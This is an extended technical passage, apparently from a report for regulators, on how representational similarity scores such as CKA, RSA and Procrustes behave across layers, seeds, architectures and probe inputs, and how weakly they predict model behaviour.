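Width still matters among otherwise similar models. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of image models within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members differ in width but share their training method and data. On 1,024 images, the similarity score a pair needed to count as better than chance rose with the pair's combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

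### Searching for the best layer

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, and two 80-layer models give 6,400. More comparisons raise the best score by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues show that, for unrelated models, the expected best-match score is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, M is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. Going from 1,024 comparisons to 6,400 raises the √(log M) factor by only 12%. Neighbouring layers also tend to be alike, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. In simulations with pure noise, though, 128-layer models got clearly higher best-match scores than two-layer ones.

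In real models, luck is probably a smaller part of the problem than differences in baseline between layers. Layers of the same model differ in participation ratio, and therefore in baseline, so a search for the highest CKA favours the layers where chance agreement is highest. Shi and colleagues checked this by comparing four families of language models with image models. In all four, the best score that shuffled data could reach closely followed the largest baseline of any layer pair.

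### Removing the diagonal

Since the trouble comes largely from the diagonal, one remedy is to leave it out. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, explain that the diagonal terms compare each input with itself, which says nothing about how a model relates different inputs. Their share of the total shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so they matter most when inputs are few. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. If K̃ and L̃ are the results and 1 is a column of ones, it computes

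H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centring. Shi and colleagues prove that the average score over shuffles is exactly zero, with a typical deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))). For 200 inputs that is 0.007, whatever the width. The unrelated pair that scored 0.95 would now score within 0.01 or 0.02 of zero, sometimes slightly below it.

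In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, debiased CKA stayed at zero for random matrices and shuffled brain data. It rose above zero only for some of the unshuffled brain-scan data, where it reproduced an earlier finding that early layers of image networks match early visual areas best. Ordinary CKA's baseline had hidden this pattern.

Debiased CKA understates similarity if the examiner sees only some of the units. Suppose two large populations of units represent inputs identically and have a participation ratio of 300, and the examiner records 200 units from each. The approximation in Chun and colleagues' paper on alignment gives a debiased CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1. They offer a further correction, but it requires the activations themselves, not just Gram matrices. If a company handed over only a sample of its model's units to protect its secrets, the model could therefore look less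 similar to a rival's than it is.

### Calibrating against shuffles

Debiasing in this form works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any measure, including Procrustes similarity, because it estimates the baseline by brute force. They call it null calibration:

1. Compute the score s with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle model B's rows at random and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
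3. Pool the shuffled scores with s, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Report the calibrated score, where s_max is the highest score the measure allows, usually 1:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

Any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0, and a perfect match stays at 1. The same shuffles also give a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

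Calibration can change which pair of models looks more alike. In an invented example, a pair of wide models scores 0.96 against a threshold of 0.955, and a pair with fewer effective dimensions scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.22. Their calibrated scores are 0.11 and 0.49, respectively.

If the examiner reports the best match over many layers, they have to apply each shuffle to all of B's layers at once and compute τ from the best match in each shuffle. Correcting every layer pair separately and then picking the best one leaves some of the inflation. The correction is fast for CKA, about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card, but slower for Procrustes, which needs a new fit after every shuffle.

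The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the probe set contains ten paraphrases of each question, for example, shuffling the inputs freely separates those paraphrases and makes the p-values invalid. The examiner would have to keep each question's paraphrases together when shuffling.

### What is left of the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other processes text. If so, the best models from different companies would converge even if no company copied another. But more capable models have usually also been wider and deeper, so a rising similarity score could be partly or wholly an artefact of size.

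Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with calibration. They paired 12 language models with 17 image models, for 204 pairs, and used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The image model processed the picture and the language model its caption, so matching rows of the two matrices described the same item. For each pair, they took the score from the best-matching layers, then examined how strongly it tracked the language model's capability.

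| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours (k = 10) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall layout, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. But when they used a version of CKA that responds to the exact distances between close neighbours, no alignment remained after calibration. Their claim that the global trend "largely disappears" fits debiased CKA better than ordinary CKA, where the remaining correlation of 0.45 is still moderate.

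*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up whether a measure is local or global with whether it depends on how far apart inputs are. Neighbour overlap is local and records only which inputs are close together, while CKA is global and also depends on the distances between them. To separate the two properties, the paper uses a global measure that ignores the sizes of those distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

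On the same 204 pairs, with similar calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the two models. Under a mild penalty, which cuts the weight by about 9% for a 10% difference, local and global agreement both stayed above 80% of their original levels. Under a stronger penalty, which cuts the weight by about 61% for the same difference, they fell to 39% and 35%, and the trend with model size weakened too. On this reading, models are similar in which things they represent as related, both locally and globally, but much less similar in how far apart they place them.

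The global part of that conclusion looks weak. Shi and colleagues, replying in October, point out that a minimum spanning tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour. On similar pairs of models, these links made up about 88% of those shared by the two models' trees, so tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining links agreed more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

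They also found a problem with calibrating the best match over layers. Suppose a middle layer scores 0.40 against a baseline of 0.05, and a late layer scores 0.35 against a baseline of 0.30. The best score comes from the middle layer, but the threshold, 0.30, comes from the late layer, where shuffled data scores highest. Calibration then reduces 0.40 to about 0.14, whereas calibrating the middle layer alone would give about 0.37. If the highest baseline grows quickly with model size, this can erase or reverse a trend.

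In three of the four model families tested, larger models seem to have looked more alike only because they were larger. Calibration moved the correlation between CKA and size from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When the layer was fixed in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. The evidence is thin, with only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's frontier models.

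Data preparation matters at least as much. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. It also fell from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, where the trend had persisted after every other correction.

Size inflates the scores, but it is still unclear whether it explains all of the global convergence. The evidence for growing local agreement is stronger, though it can depend on the choice of preprocessing. For a regulator, it is probably safest to fix the layer and the preprocessing before seeing any scores, and to use debiased CKA. Calibration changed that measure's trends by no more than 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' four model families. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues report for the same measure.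 However, they calculated the trend across all language models together, whereas Shi and colleagues calculated it within each family, which may explain some of the difference.

### Better than chance is a low bar

Calibration can reject the hypothesis that two models are unrelated. In Gröger and colleagues' test, all 204 pairs, each made up of a language model and an image model, passed at the 5% level on both global and local measures. If models with such different inputs are reliably more alike than chance, two frontier language models trained on much of the same web text will almost certainly pass as well. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from finding that two companies' models are "significantly similar".

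A calibrated score of 0.4 means the raw score lies 40% of the way from the chance threshold to a perfect match. It doesn't show whether the models share a weakness, or whether 0.4 is high for models of their kind. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity "has no ground-truth scale".

Even a calibrated score can change meaning when the test gets bigger. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between language and image models on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures, always with ten neighbours. As the sets grew, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance explains only part of this, since the score still fell from about 0.05 to 0.008 after the chance baseline was subtracted. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to each input, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. Scores stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours increased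 in proportion to the number of pictures. If a rule set a minimum overlap without fixing both the number of pictures and the number of neighbours, a company could pass or fail depending on the size of the test.

To judge whether two models are "alike enough", an examiner has to compare their similarity score with scores from pairs whose relationship is already known, such as a model and its fine-tuned copy, or two training runs that differ only in random seed.

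## Does the verdict hold across training seeds, architectures and test inputs?

Two training runs that differ only in seed give roughly the highest similarity score a regulator could expect from separately trained models. This score is usually high in small networks, but it drops sharply in some very wide or deep ones because a few inputs determine the score. There seem to be no published CKA or RSA scores between seeds for language models of frontier size. Changing the architecture or the probe inputs also changes the scores, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with what the models have learned.

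### Matching layers between seeds

Kornblith and colleagues devised a test with a known right answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each from a different seed, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For every layer in one copy, they found the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score. The correct match is the layer in the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess would be right about one time in nine.

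They ran the same test on ten transformers that translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers. The inputs were 75,804 tokens, with one row per token. Each sublayer performs four operations in turn, and they tried reading the activations after each one.

| Measure | Correct matches, image networks | Correct matches, transformers (worst to best reading point) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% to 95.6% |
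| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 99.1% | 89.1% to 98.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9% to 83.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% to 96.1% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 75.9% to 89.5% |
| CCA | 1.4% | 85.3% to 94.9% |

The Gaussian version of CKA replaces each inner product with a number that shrinks as the distance between two inputs grows. The table shows results for the middle Gaussian width. At a narrower width, accuracy on the image networks fell to 80.6%.

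CKA's lead in the image column is a large part of the case for it, but linear CKA has no such lead in the transformer column, where PWCCA beat it at three of the four reading points. Linear CKA did worst after the last operation, when the sublayer adds its result back to the residual stream. Language models are usually read at this point. CKA did better on BERT, an older language model. When Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models that differ only in seed, layer 7 of one was closer under CKA to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Under PWCCA, changing the seed could make more difference than even a large change in depth.

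A measure passes this test if the correct layer gets the highest score, whether that score is 0.9 or 0.3. The test does not check the level of the score, which a regulator also needs. A high score between seeds also does not mean that the representations agree throughout. Kornblith and colleagues found that two seeds shared only about ten directions in the last layer before the output, which had 64 units. Ten was also the number of classes. The shared directions had the most variance, so they dominate CKA.

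### Language models trained more than once

Language models are rarely trained more than once with different seeds because each run costs as much as the first. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public set of repeated runs for models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten seeds, counting the runs that already existed. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

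Accuracy was much the same across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. Models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The classifiers did about equally well across seeds.

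That is good evidence that models from different seeds contain the same basic information, but weaker evidence that they arrange it in the same way. The square and the diamond, X and Z, would also pass such a test, because a linear readout can recover the same facts from both, even though their CKA is 0.78. McCann's finding that a single rotation nearly aligns different seeds of Pythia-70m is more direct evidence of shared geometry, though only for a very small model.

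*Logic Before Language* (2026) provides weaker evidence of consistency across seeds than it appears to. It computed CKA between every pair of layers within a 254-million-parameter model, repeated this for three seeds, and found that the resulting grids of scores were highly correlated. But it compared only these within-model patterns and never compared one model's activations with another's. Two models can have the same grid while their representations have little in common, as happened with large image networks.

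### When a few inputs decide the score

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained image networks of many widths and depths, with ten seeds each. In the widest and deepest networks, a long run of consecutive layers, which they call a block, had almost the same representation. The block appeared in every seed they plotted. But across seeds, the layers inside the blocks were highly dissimilar, while layers outside them still showed some similarity. Smaller networks had no block, and their representations were similar across seeds.

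Inside a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variance, so CKA measures little more than whether the two models' top directions match. A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), traced that direction to a small group of images whose values along it were orders of magnitude above the median.

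The dominant images depended on the seed. They had blue backgrounds in one run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. A plain blue square activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did. When Nguyen and colleagues dropped the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one of them dropping 1% was enough.

A few inputs with very large activations can badly distort a comparison. Suppose two models represent 980 of 1,000 probe inputs identically. Ten of the other inputs produce activations in model A that are 50 times as large as the rest and all point in one direction. The remaining ten do the same in model B. The models' CKA is about 0, but it would be 1 without those twenty inputs. CKA can just as easily be too high. If the same ten inputs dominate both models, it exceeds 0.99 even if the models have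 nothing in common on the other 990. Debiasing doesn't fix this, since both of Nguyen and colleagues' studies already used the debiased estimator.

It is unclear how often this happens in language models. The blocks appeared in networks that were large relative to their training data, and even fairly narrow networks developed them when Nguyen and colleagues cut the training set. Frontier language models train on vastly more text, so this cause may be absent. *Model Internal Sleuthing* still found the same symptom in some language models, where one or two directions dominate the variance. A few outlier units cause this, and each model would need to be checked to see whether a few inputs do too.

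The check takes little compute. The examiner sorts the probe inputs by the size of their centred activations, drops the top 1% and then the top 10%, and recomputes the score each time. If the verdict changes, it depended on the dropped inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues found that training choices also affect the block. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced it, and penalising the top direction removed it without making the network less accurate on new images. Two companies' models could therefore get a low similarity score because of a training difference that hardly affects what the models can do.

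### Different architectures, same task

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks that solve the same problem get similar scores. They trained 2,880 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on each of three tasks. In one task, the network had to remember the last non-zero signal on each of three channels. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions (the function applied to each unit), three widths, four regularisation strengths and 30 seeds, and all of them reached low error.

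SVCCA nevertheless sorted the networks into clusters by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters. Maheswaranathan and colleagues then studied how the networks did the task by finding their fixed points, the states in which a network remains until a new signal arrives. A typical network on the memory task had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered signals. The routes between fixed points were nearly the same in all the architectures, so the similarity measures had separated networks that did the task in much the same way. However, on another task, which required adding up a noisy signal, the fixed points still clustered by activation function.

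On that task, SVCCA rated some trained networks as more similar to untrained networks than to other trained ones. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, resembled each other whether or not they were trained, and they differed from networks with the smoother tanh function. A regulator would want a measure that is more sensitive to training than to the activation function. CKA may be less prone to this error. In Kornblith and colleagues' image networks, it gave much lower similarity scores to pairs of one trained and one untrained network than to pairs of trained networks.

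Transformers and convolutional networks, which build up their analysis of an image from small patches, both classify images well. In 2021, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues found "striking differences" in internal structure between large vision models of the two types.

Architectural differences don't always dominate the comparison. Outside the blocks, Nguyen and colleagues found that wide and deep networks resembled each other at about the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through one matched a layer halfway through the other. Most frontier language models are transformers, which probably rules out the most extreme mismatches. But their developers keep many design details private, and a low score between two companies' models may reflect one of those details, so it is weak evidence that the models have learned different things.

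### From one set of inputs to another

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models' similarity on one dataset predicts their similarity on another. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the pairs' scores between datasets.

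The correlation between models' similarity on one dataset and on another averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. Similarity on one dataset therefore accounts for a bit more than half of the variation in similarity on another. This correlation is useful for ranking pairs of models, but much less useful for setting a threshold. If every score fell by 0.3 from one dataset to the next, the correlation would still be perfect, but many pairs would drop below the threshold.

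Similarity scores on some datasets, particularly medical images and photographs of aircraft types, were poor predictors of scores on almost any other dataset. A regulator interested in a specialised risk, such as help with biological weapons, might have the same problem if it relied on scores from general text. Scores were fairly steady across datasets for pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity, and varied most for pairs in the middle, where two companies' models are likely to fall.

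The training objective affected the consistency of similarities more than architecture or size did. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so its representation generalizes less well to images outside them. They acknowledge that objective and training data are partly confounded in their sample, because only caption-trained models had the very largest datasets.

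Language models start by learning to predict the next token, which is also self-supervised, so similarities between them may carry over fairly well. But companies then train their models further in different ways to follow instructions and to reason, and a study of vision models can't show how this affects the similarity scores.

### What sixteen language models agree on

Wu and Khosla provide the best evidence on how probe inputs affect similarity scores for language models. Their local score is the correlation between two models' sentence distances, calculated only for pairs in which at least one sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. On web text, the global RSA was 0.53, while the local score with 10,000 sentences was only about 0.10 for k = 50 and 0.31 for k = 2,000.

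The gap probably overstates how much worse the models agree on fine distinctions. Correlations tend to fall when only a narrow range of distances remains, and keeping pairs that are close in either model also includes many that are close in only one. Wu and Khosla show that the local score need not be lower, using a constructed example in which two models share neighbourhoods but not the overall layout and score 1.00 locally and 0.14 globally. We can't tell from this example how much of the drop on real sentences comes from the selection.

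They also varied the sentences themselves. Scores in the table are comparable within an experiment but not necessarily between experiments.

| Experiment | Probe inputs | Average RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both models read the same related sentences | Unrelated sentences, for reference | 0.48 |
| | Different wordings of one task | 0.52 |
| | Different wordings of one meaning | 0.50 |
| | Sentences from one context | 0.46 |
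| | Same relation, different names | 0.44 |
| | Same grammar, different content | 0.33 |
| One model reads an altered version | No alteration | 0.47 |
| | Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| | Same words in random order | 0.22 |
| | Content words only, in random order | 0.21 |
| Both models read the same degraded text | One word replaced by a made-up word | 0.48 |
| | Lists of real words | 0.38 |
| | Sentences with made-up content words | 0.34 |
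| | Lists of made-up words | 0.31 |

Rewording the probe inputs makes little difference, which helps a regulator who has to keep the exact inputs secret and replace them from time to time. Changing the sentence type matters more, as the drop to 0.33 for sentences with the same grammar shows.

The 0.31 for made-up words is harder to dismiss because RSA's chance level is close to zero. The models arrange meaningless strings in similar ways, perhaps because of the strings' length or spelling. Some of the similarity on ordinary sentences probably has the same source. An examiner could run nonsense inputs alongside the real ones, since a score that barely exceeds the nonsense score is weak evidence of shared meaning.

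Wu and Khosla also tested which parts of a sentence's meaning the agreement depends on. They correlated one model's distances between ordinary sentences with the other model's distances between ordinary and altered ones. If the agreement depends on the altered feature, the correlation should drop. Changing the logical scope, for example from nobody riding a bicycle to a person riding it, cut the RSA correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. The correlation barely changed when they swapped the roles in an event (the doctor advises the president instead of the reverse), reversed the order of events or rearranged clauses. Procrustes and a linear mapping between the models gave the same pattern.

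A high RSA score is therefore no evidence that two models agree on who did what to whom. This matters for safety testing, where who is attacking whom may determine whether a request is acceptable or dangerous. The result for logical scope is more encouraging, but the altered sentences also contain different words, so Wu and Khosla accept that they cannot isolate the cause. The effect grew through the middle layers, though, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the only cause.

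These averages come from 16 models, eight of which are encoders such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once and don't generate text as a chatbot does. Only six are recent open language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, so only 15 of the 120 possible pairs are between two recent models. All the text was in English. Two current frontier models might well score higher than 0.53 when compared, and their sensitivity to event roles could differ too.

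### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are most stable when only one thing changes. Comparing two versions of one company's model at the same layer and on the same inputs avoids most of the problems above. Rankings of model pairs and scores near either extreme carry over reasonably well between similar datasets. A middling score between two companies' models, measured on one set of inputs, is unstable and hard to interpret. A fixed threshold for such scores would be worse, because it relies on a given score meaning the same thing in every comparison.

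*Lost but not erased* (2026) shows how reference pairs can help interpret an RSA score. It studied speech models that learn one language and then switch to another. The ceiling was the RSA between models trained on the second language from different seeds, and the floor was the RSA between models trained on different languages with no overlap in their data. The retrained models' scores could then be compared with both.

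A regulator would struggle to build either reference for frontier models. Competing models probably share much of their web text, so no pair is an obvious choice for setting the floor. For the ceiling, a company would have to train its model a second time. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten seeds for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but its developers had not released the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Extrapolating from small models is risky because Nguyen and colleagues' ceiling fell sharply as the networks grew.

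### What the protocol has to fix

Two examiners who use the same models and probe sentences can still produce different matrices. A cross-company protocol would have to specify the following choices before anyone sees a score.

The first choice to settle is which checkpoint to compare, because representations keep changing during training. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, followed image networks over as many as 4,000 passes through the training data. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, the first layer ended up more like its random starting state than like its state at the best earlier checkpoints. Plain gradient descent didn't have this effect. The exact result may not carry over to language models, which don't normally repeat their data thousands of times. The protocol should still name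 the checkpoint, preferably the one that customers use.

The choice of layer can change which inputs count as similar. In the first layer, Wu and Khosla's models agreed more when one of them read scrambled sentences than when it read paraphrases, but deeper in the network the order reversed. Early layers seem to respond to which words are present, and later ones more to how the words fit together. Relative depth is a sensible way to match models with different numbers of layers, but the protocol must also state the exact point within the layer where representations are read. In Kornblith and colleagues' transformers, linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% across four such points.

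Token pooling is the rule for turning a sentence's tokens into rows. Wu and Khosla averaged over tokens, Kornblith and colleagues gave each token its own row, and *Logic Before Language* used only the last token when it measured the spread of variance in its models. In models that process text from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. An average includes tokens that the model processed before it reached the important part, and in a long prompt it can dilute the effect of a single "not".

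When companies use different tokenizers, one row per token is impractical unless the examiner first merges tokens into whole words. Averaging over tokens avoids the mismatch, but the tokenizer can still affect the result. A rare chemical name might be one token in one model and six in another, so it would get more weight in the second model's average. The protocol also has to specify whether to include special tokens, such as a marker for the start of a text. Wu and Khosla left them out.

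Chat models add another complication because they are trained to receive each message inside a template of markers, often with standing instructions from the developer. If the examiner leaves out the template, the model is tested in a condition that customers never see, but including it means giving each company's model a different text. If the examiner uses only the last token's activations, that token may belong to the template. Averaging over all tokens gives the template more weight when the message is short, so message length affects the result. Averaging over only the message's tokens avoids this, though the template can still influence their activations.

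Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps differ between models and often between two runs of the same model. Every measure here requires both models to process the same input, which they no longer do once the reasoning begins. The examiner can compare activations from just before that point, but this misses whatever the models work out later. The examiner can instead keep the input the same by giving both models the same prewritten reasoning, but neither model would necessarily have written it.

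Numerical precision is probably the smallest of these problems for CKA. Wu and Khosla ran their seven-billion-parameter models in 16-bit half precision. Depending on the format, the rounding error for a single number is at most about 0.05% or 0.4%. Such errors hardly affect a sum over thousands of inputs, but they can change which of two almost equally close inputs counts as the nearest neighbour. Companies may also serve compressed versions of their models, with weights stored far less precisely, and the protocol would have to specify which version it covers.

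None of these studies measured how the tokenizer, template, reasoning or precision affects cross-model scores. An examiner could measure some of these effects by scoring a model against itself, such as with and without its template, or in full and half precision. If a model scores only 0.85 against itself after a change of template, a score of 0.80 against a competitor's model is not evidence of a real difference between the two models.

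## What does a similarity score say about how a model behaves?

Similarity scores are only loosely related to behaviour. In tests on small models, pairs with more similar representations usually gave more similar outputs, but the correlation was moderate, and it was close to zero in some of the tests most like a regulator's problem. Two models that compute exactly the same function can have a CKA near zero, and two that rely on completely different cues can have an RSA score near the maximum.

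### What the measures miss

In 2021, Ding and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to check the scores against behaviour. Popular measures gave conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in random seed learn similar representations. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes. PWCCA responded too much to irrelevant changes, such as a new seed, and CKA responded too little to relevant ones.

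In one experiment, researchers took the last layer of BERT-base, which has 768 units, and deleted its principal directions one by one, starting with those with the least variance. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using what remained. For each similarity measure, they then found the point at which the damaged representation differed from the original by more than two BERT models with different random seeds differ from each other. An examiner using that measure couldn't tell a smaller change from ordinary variation between seeds.

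| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing about 745 of the 768 directions reduced its accuracy to below 65%, but the difference measured by CKA was no larger than that from changing the random seed.

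The cause is the weight that CKA gives to variance. If someone deletes a single principal direction that holds a share p of the total variance, the formulas for the two measures reduce to

CKA = √(1 − p² × PR)

normalised Procrustes similarity = √(1 − p)

where PR is the participation ratio. Suppose that one direction determines whether a model refuses dangerous requests, that it holds 0.1% of the variance on the probe inputs, and that the participation ratio is 50. Deleting it leaves CKA at 0.99997 and Procrustes similarity at 0.9995. Procrustes is better at registering the loss of many small directions together, which helps explain its result in the table, but neither measure would alert an examiner to the loss of this one.

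An examiner who knows which feature matters can train a probe for it in each model and compare the results, without any similarity score. The scores would be more useful for finding differences that nobody has thought to look for, but they are likely to miss such a difference if it accounts for little of the variance in the models' representations.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A regulator can find out whether two models answer a set of questions alike by putting the questions to both and comparing the answers. Comparing the models' activations is worth the extra work if similarity on ordinary inputs predicts how the models will behave on untested inputs.

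Ding and colleagues tested this too. In each collection of models or layers, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They recorded each of the others' distance from the reference and gap in accuracy, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that a greater distance always came with a larger gap.

| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
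|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and number of deleted directions | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

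The third row is probably the most encouraging result for a regulator. It covers 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned, from the same starting point, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On trick pairs, where the two sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances between models were based only on activations from ordinary sentences, yet they carried some information about which models would do badly on the trick pairs.

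In the last two rows, the models also differed in their pretraining seed, and the correlations dropped to 0.03–0.24. The correlations averaged about 0.05 for 100 image networks trained from different seeds and tested on 19 kinds of image corruption. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that two sources of variation are harder to account for than one. Either way, models from two companies differ in much more than their seeds, so the weaker results are more relevant.

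### Six tests of 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so each test uses a comparison where the right answer is reasonably clear.

Two of the tests use ten models that differ only in seed, and check whether pairs with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy, or more similar predictions on individual inputs. Three more tests use groups of five models, with each group trained differently. In the first, some groups learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In the second, the training data contain a shortcut, an artificial clue that indicates the correct label more reliably for some groups than for others. In the third, the groups get different amounts of augmentation,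 or training on altered copies of the data. A measure does well on these three tests if it rates two models from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. The sixth test checks whether a measure rates neighbouring layers of one model as more alike than distant layers.

These are the results for BERT models trained to classify film reviews:

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | PWCCA |
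|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations, with signs set so that higher is better. The other rows measure how well the similarity scores separate the groups. In those rows, 1 is perfect, and random similarity scores would get roughly the share of pairs in the same group, which is about 0.17 for five groups of five.

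CKA scores correlated with how similar two models' outputs were (0.48) but hardly at all with how similar their accuracy was (−0.06). Both results can hold because two models can each be right 90% of the time and make different mistakes, so a gap in accuracy is a crude measure of how differently they behave. The correlation with outputs still leaves about three-quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. PWCCA's correlation with outputs was negative, so pairs that scored as more alike tended to disagree more.

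Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. It didn't come first in any of the six BERT tests above, so it seems to lead in language by doing fairly well on most tests. A regulator with a specific question might therefore do better with another measure. The shortcut test is perhaps the closest to a safety question, since it measures whether two models rely on the same evidence. On that test, CKA scored 0.38 and neighbour overlap scored 0.64, which no other measure beat.

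Preprocessing also mattered. On the BERT models with random labels, Klabunde and colleagues found that normalised Procrustes scored 0.49 and raw Procrustes scored 0.86. The size of the activations evidently contained information about which models had memorised random labels, and normalising removed it.

All the models were classifiers, most of them small. The largest was a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to choose between a few labels. The tests used only the last hidden layer, except for the test of layer order. No comparable benchmark seems to exist for chat models that write long answers, and the difference between two such answers is hard to define.

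A little evidence comes from larger language models. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared how the same model answers multiple-choice questions in different languages. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, pairs of languages with more similar answers also tended to have more similar activations for translated sentences, after subtracting a baseline for unrelated sentences. But the same weights process both languages, which makes this a much easier case than comparing two companies' models.

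### Same outputs, different representations

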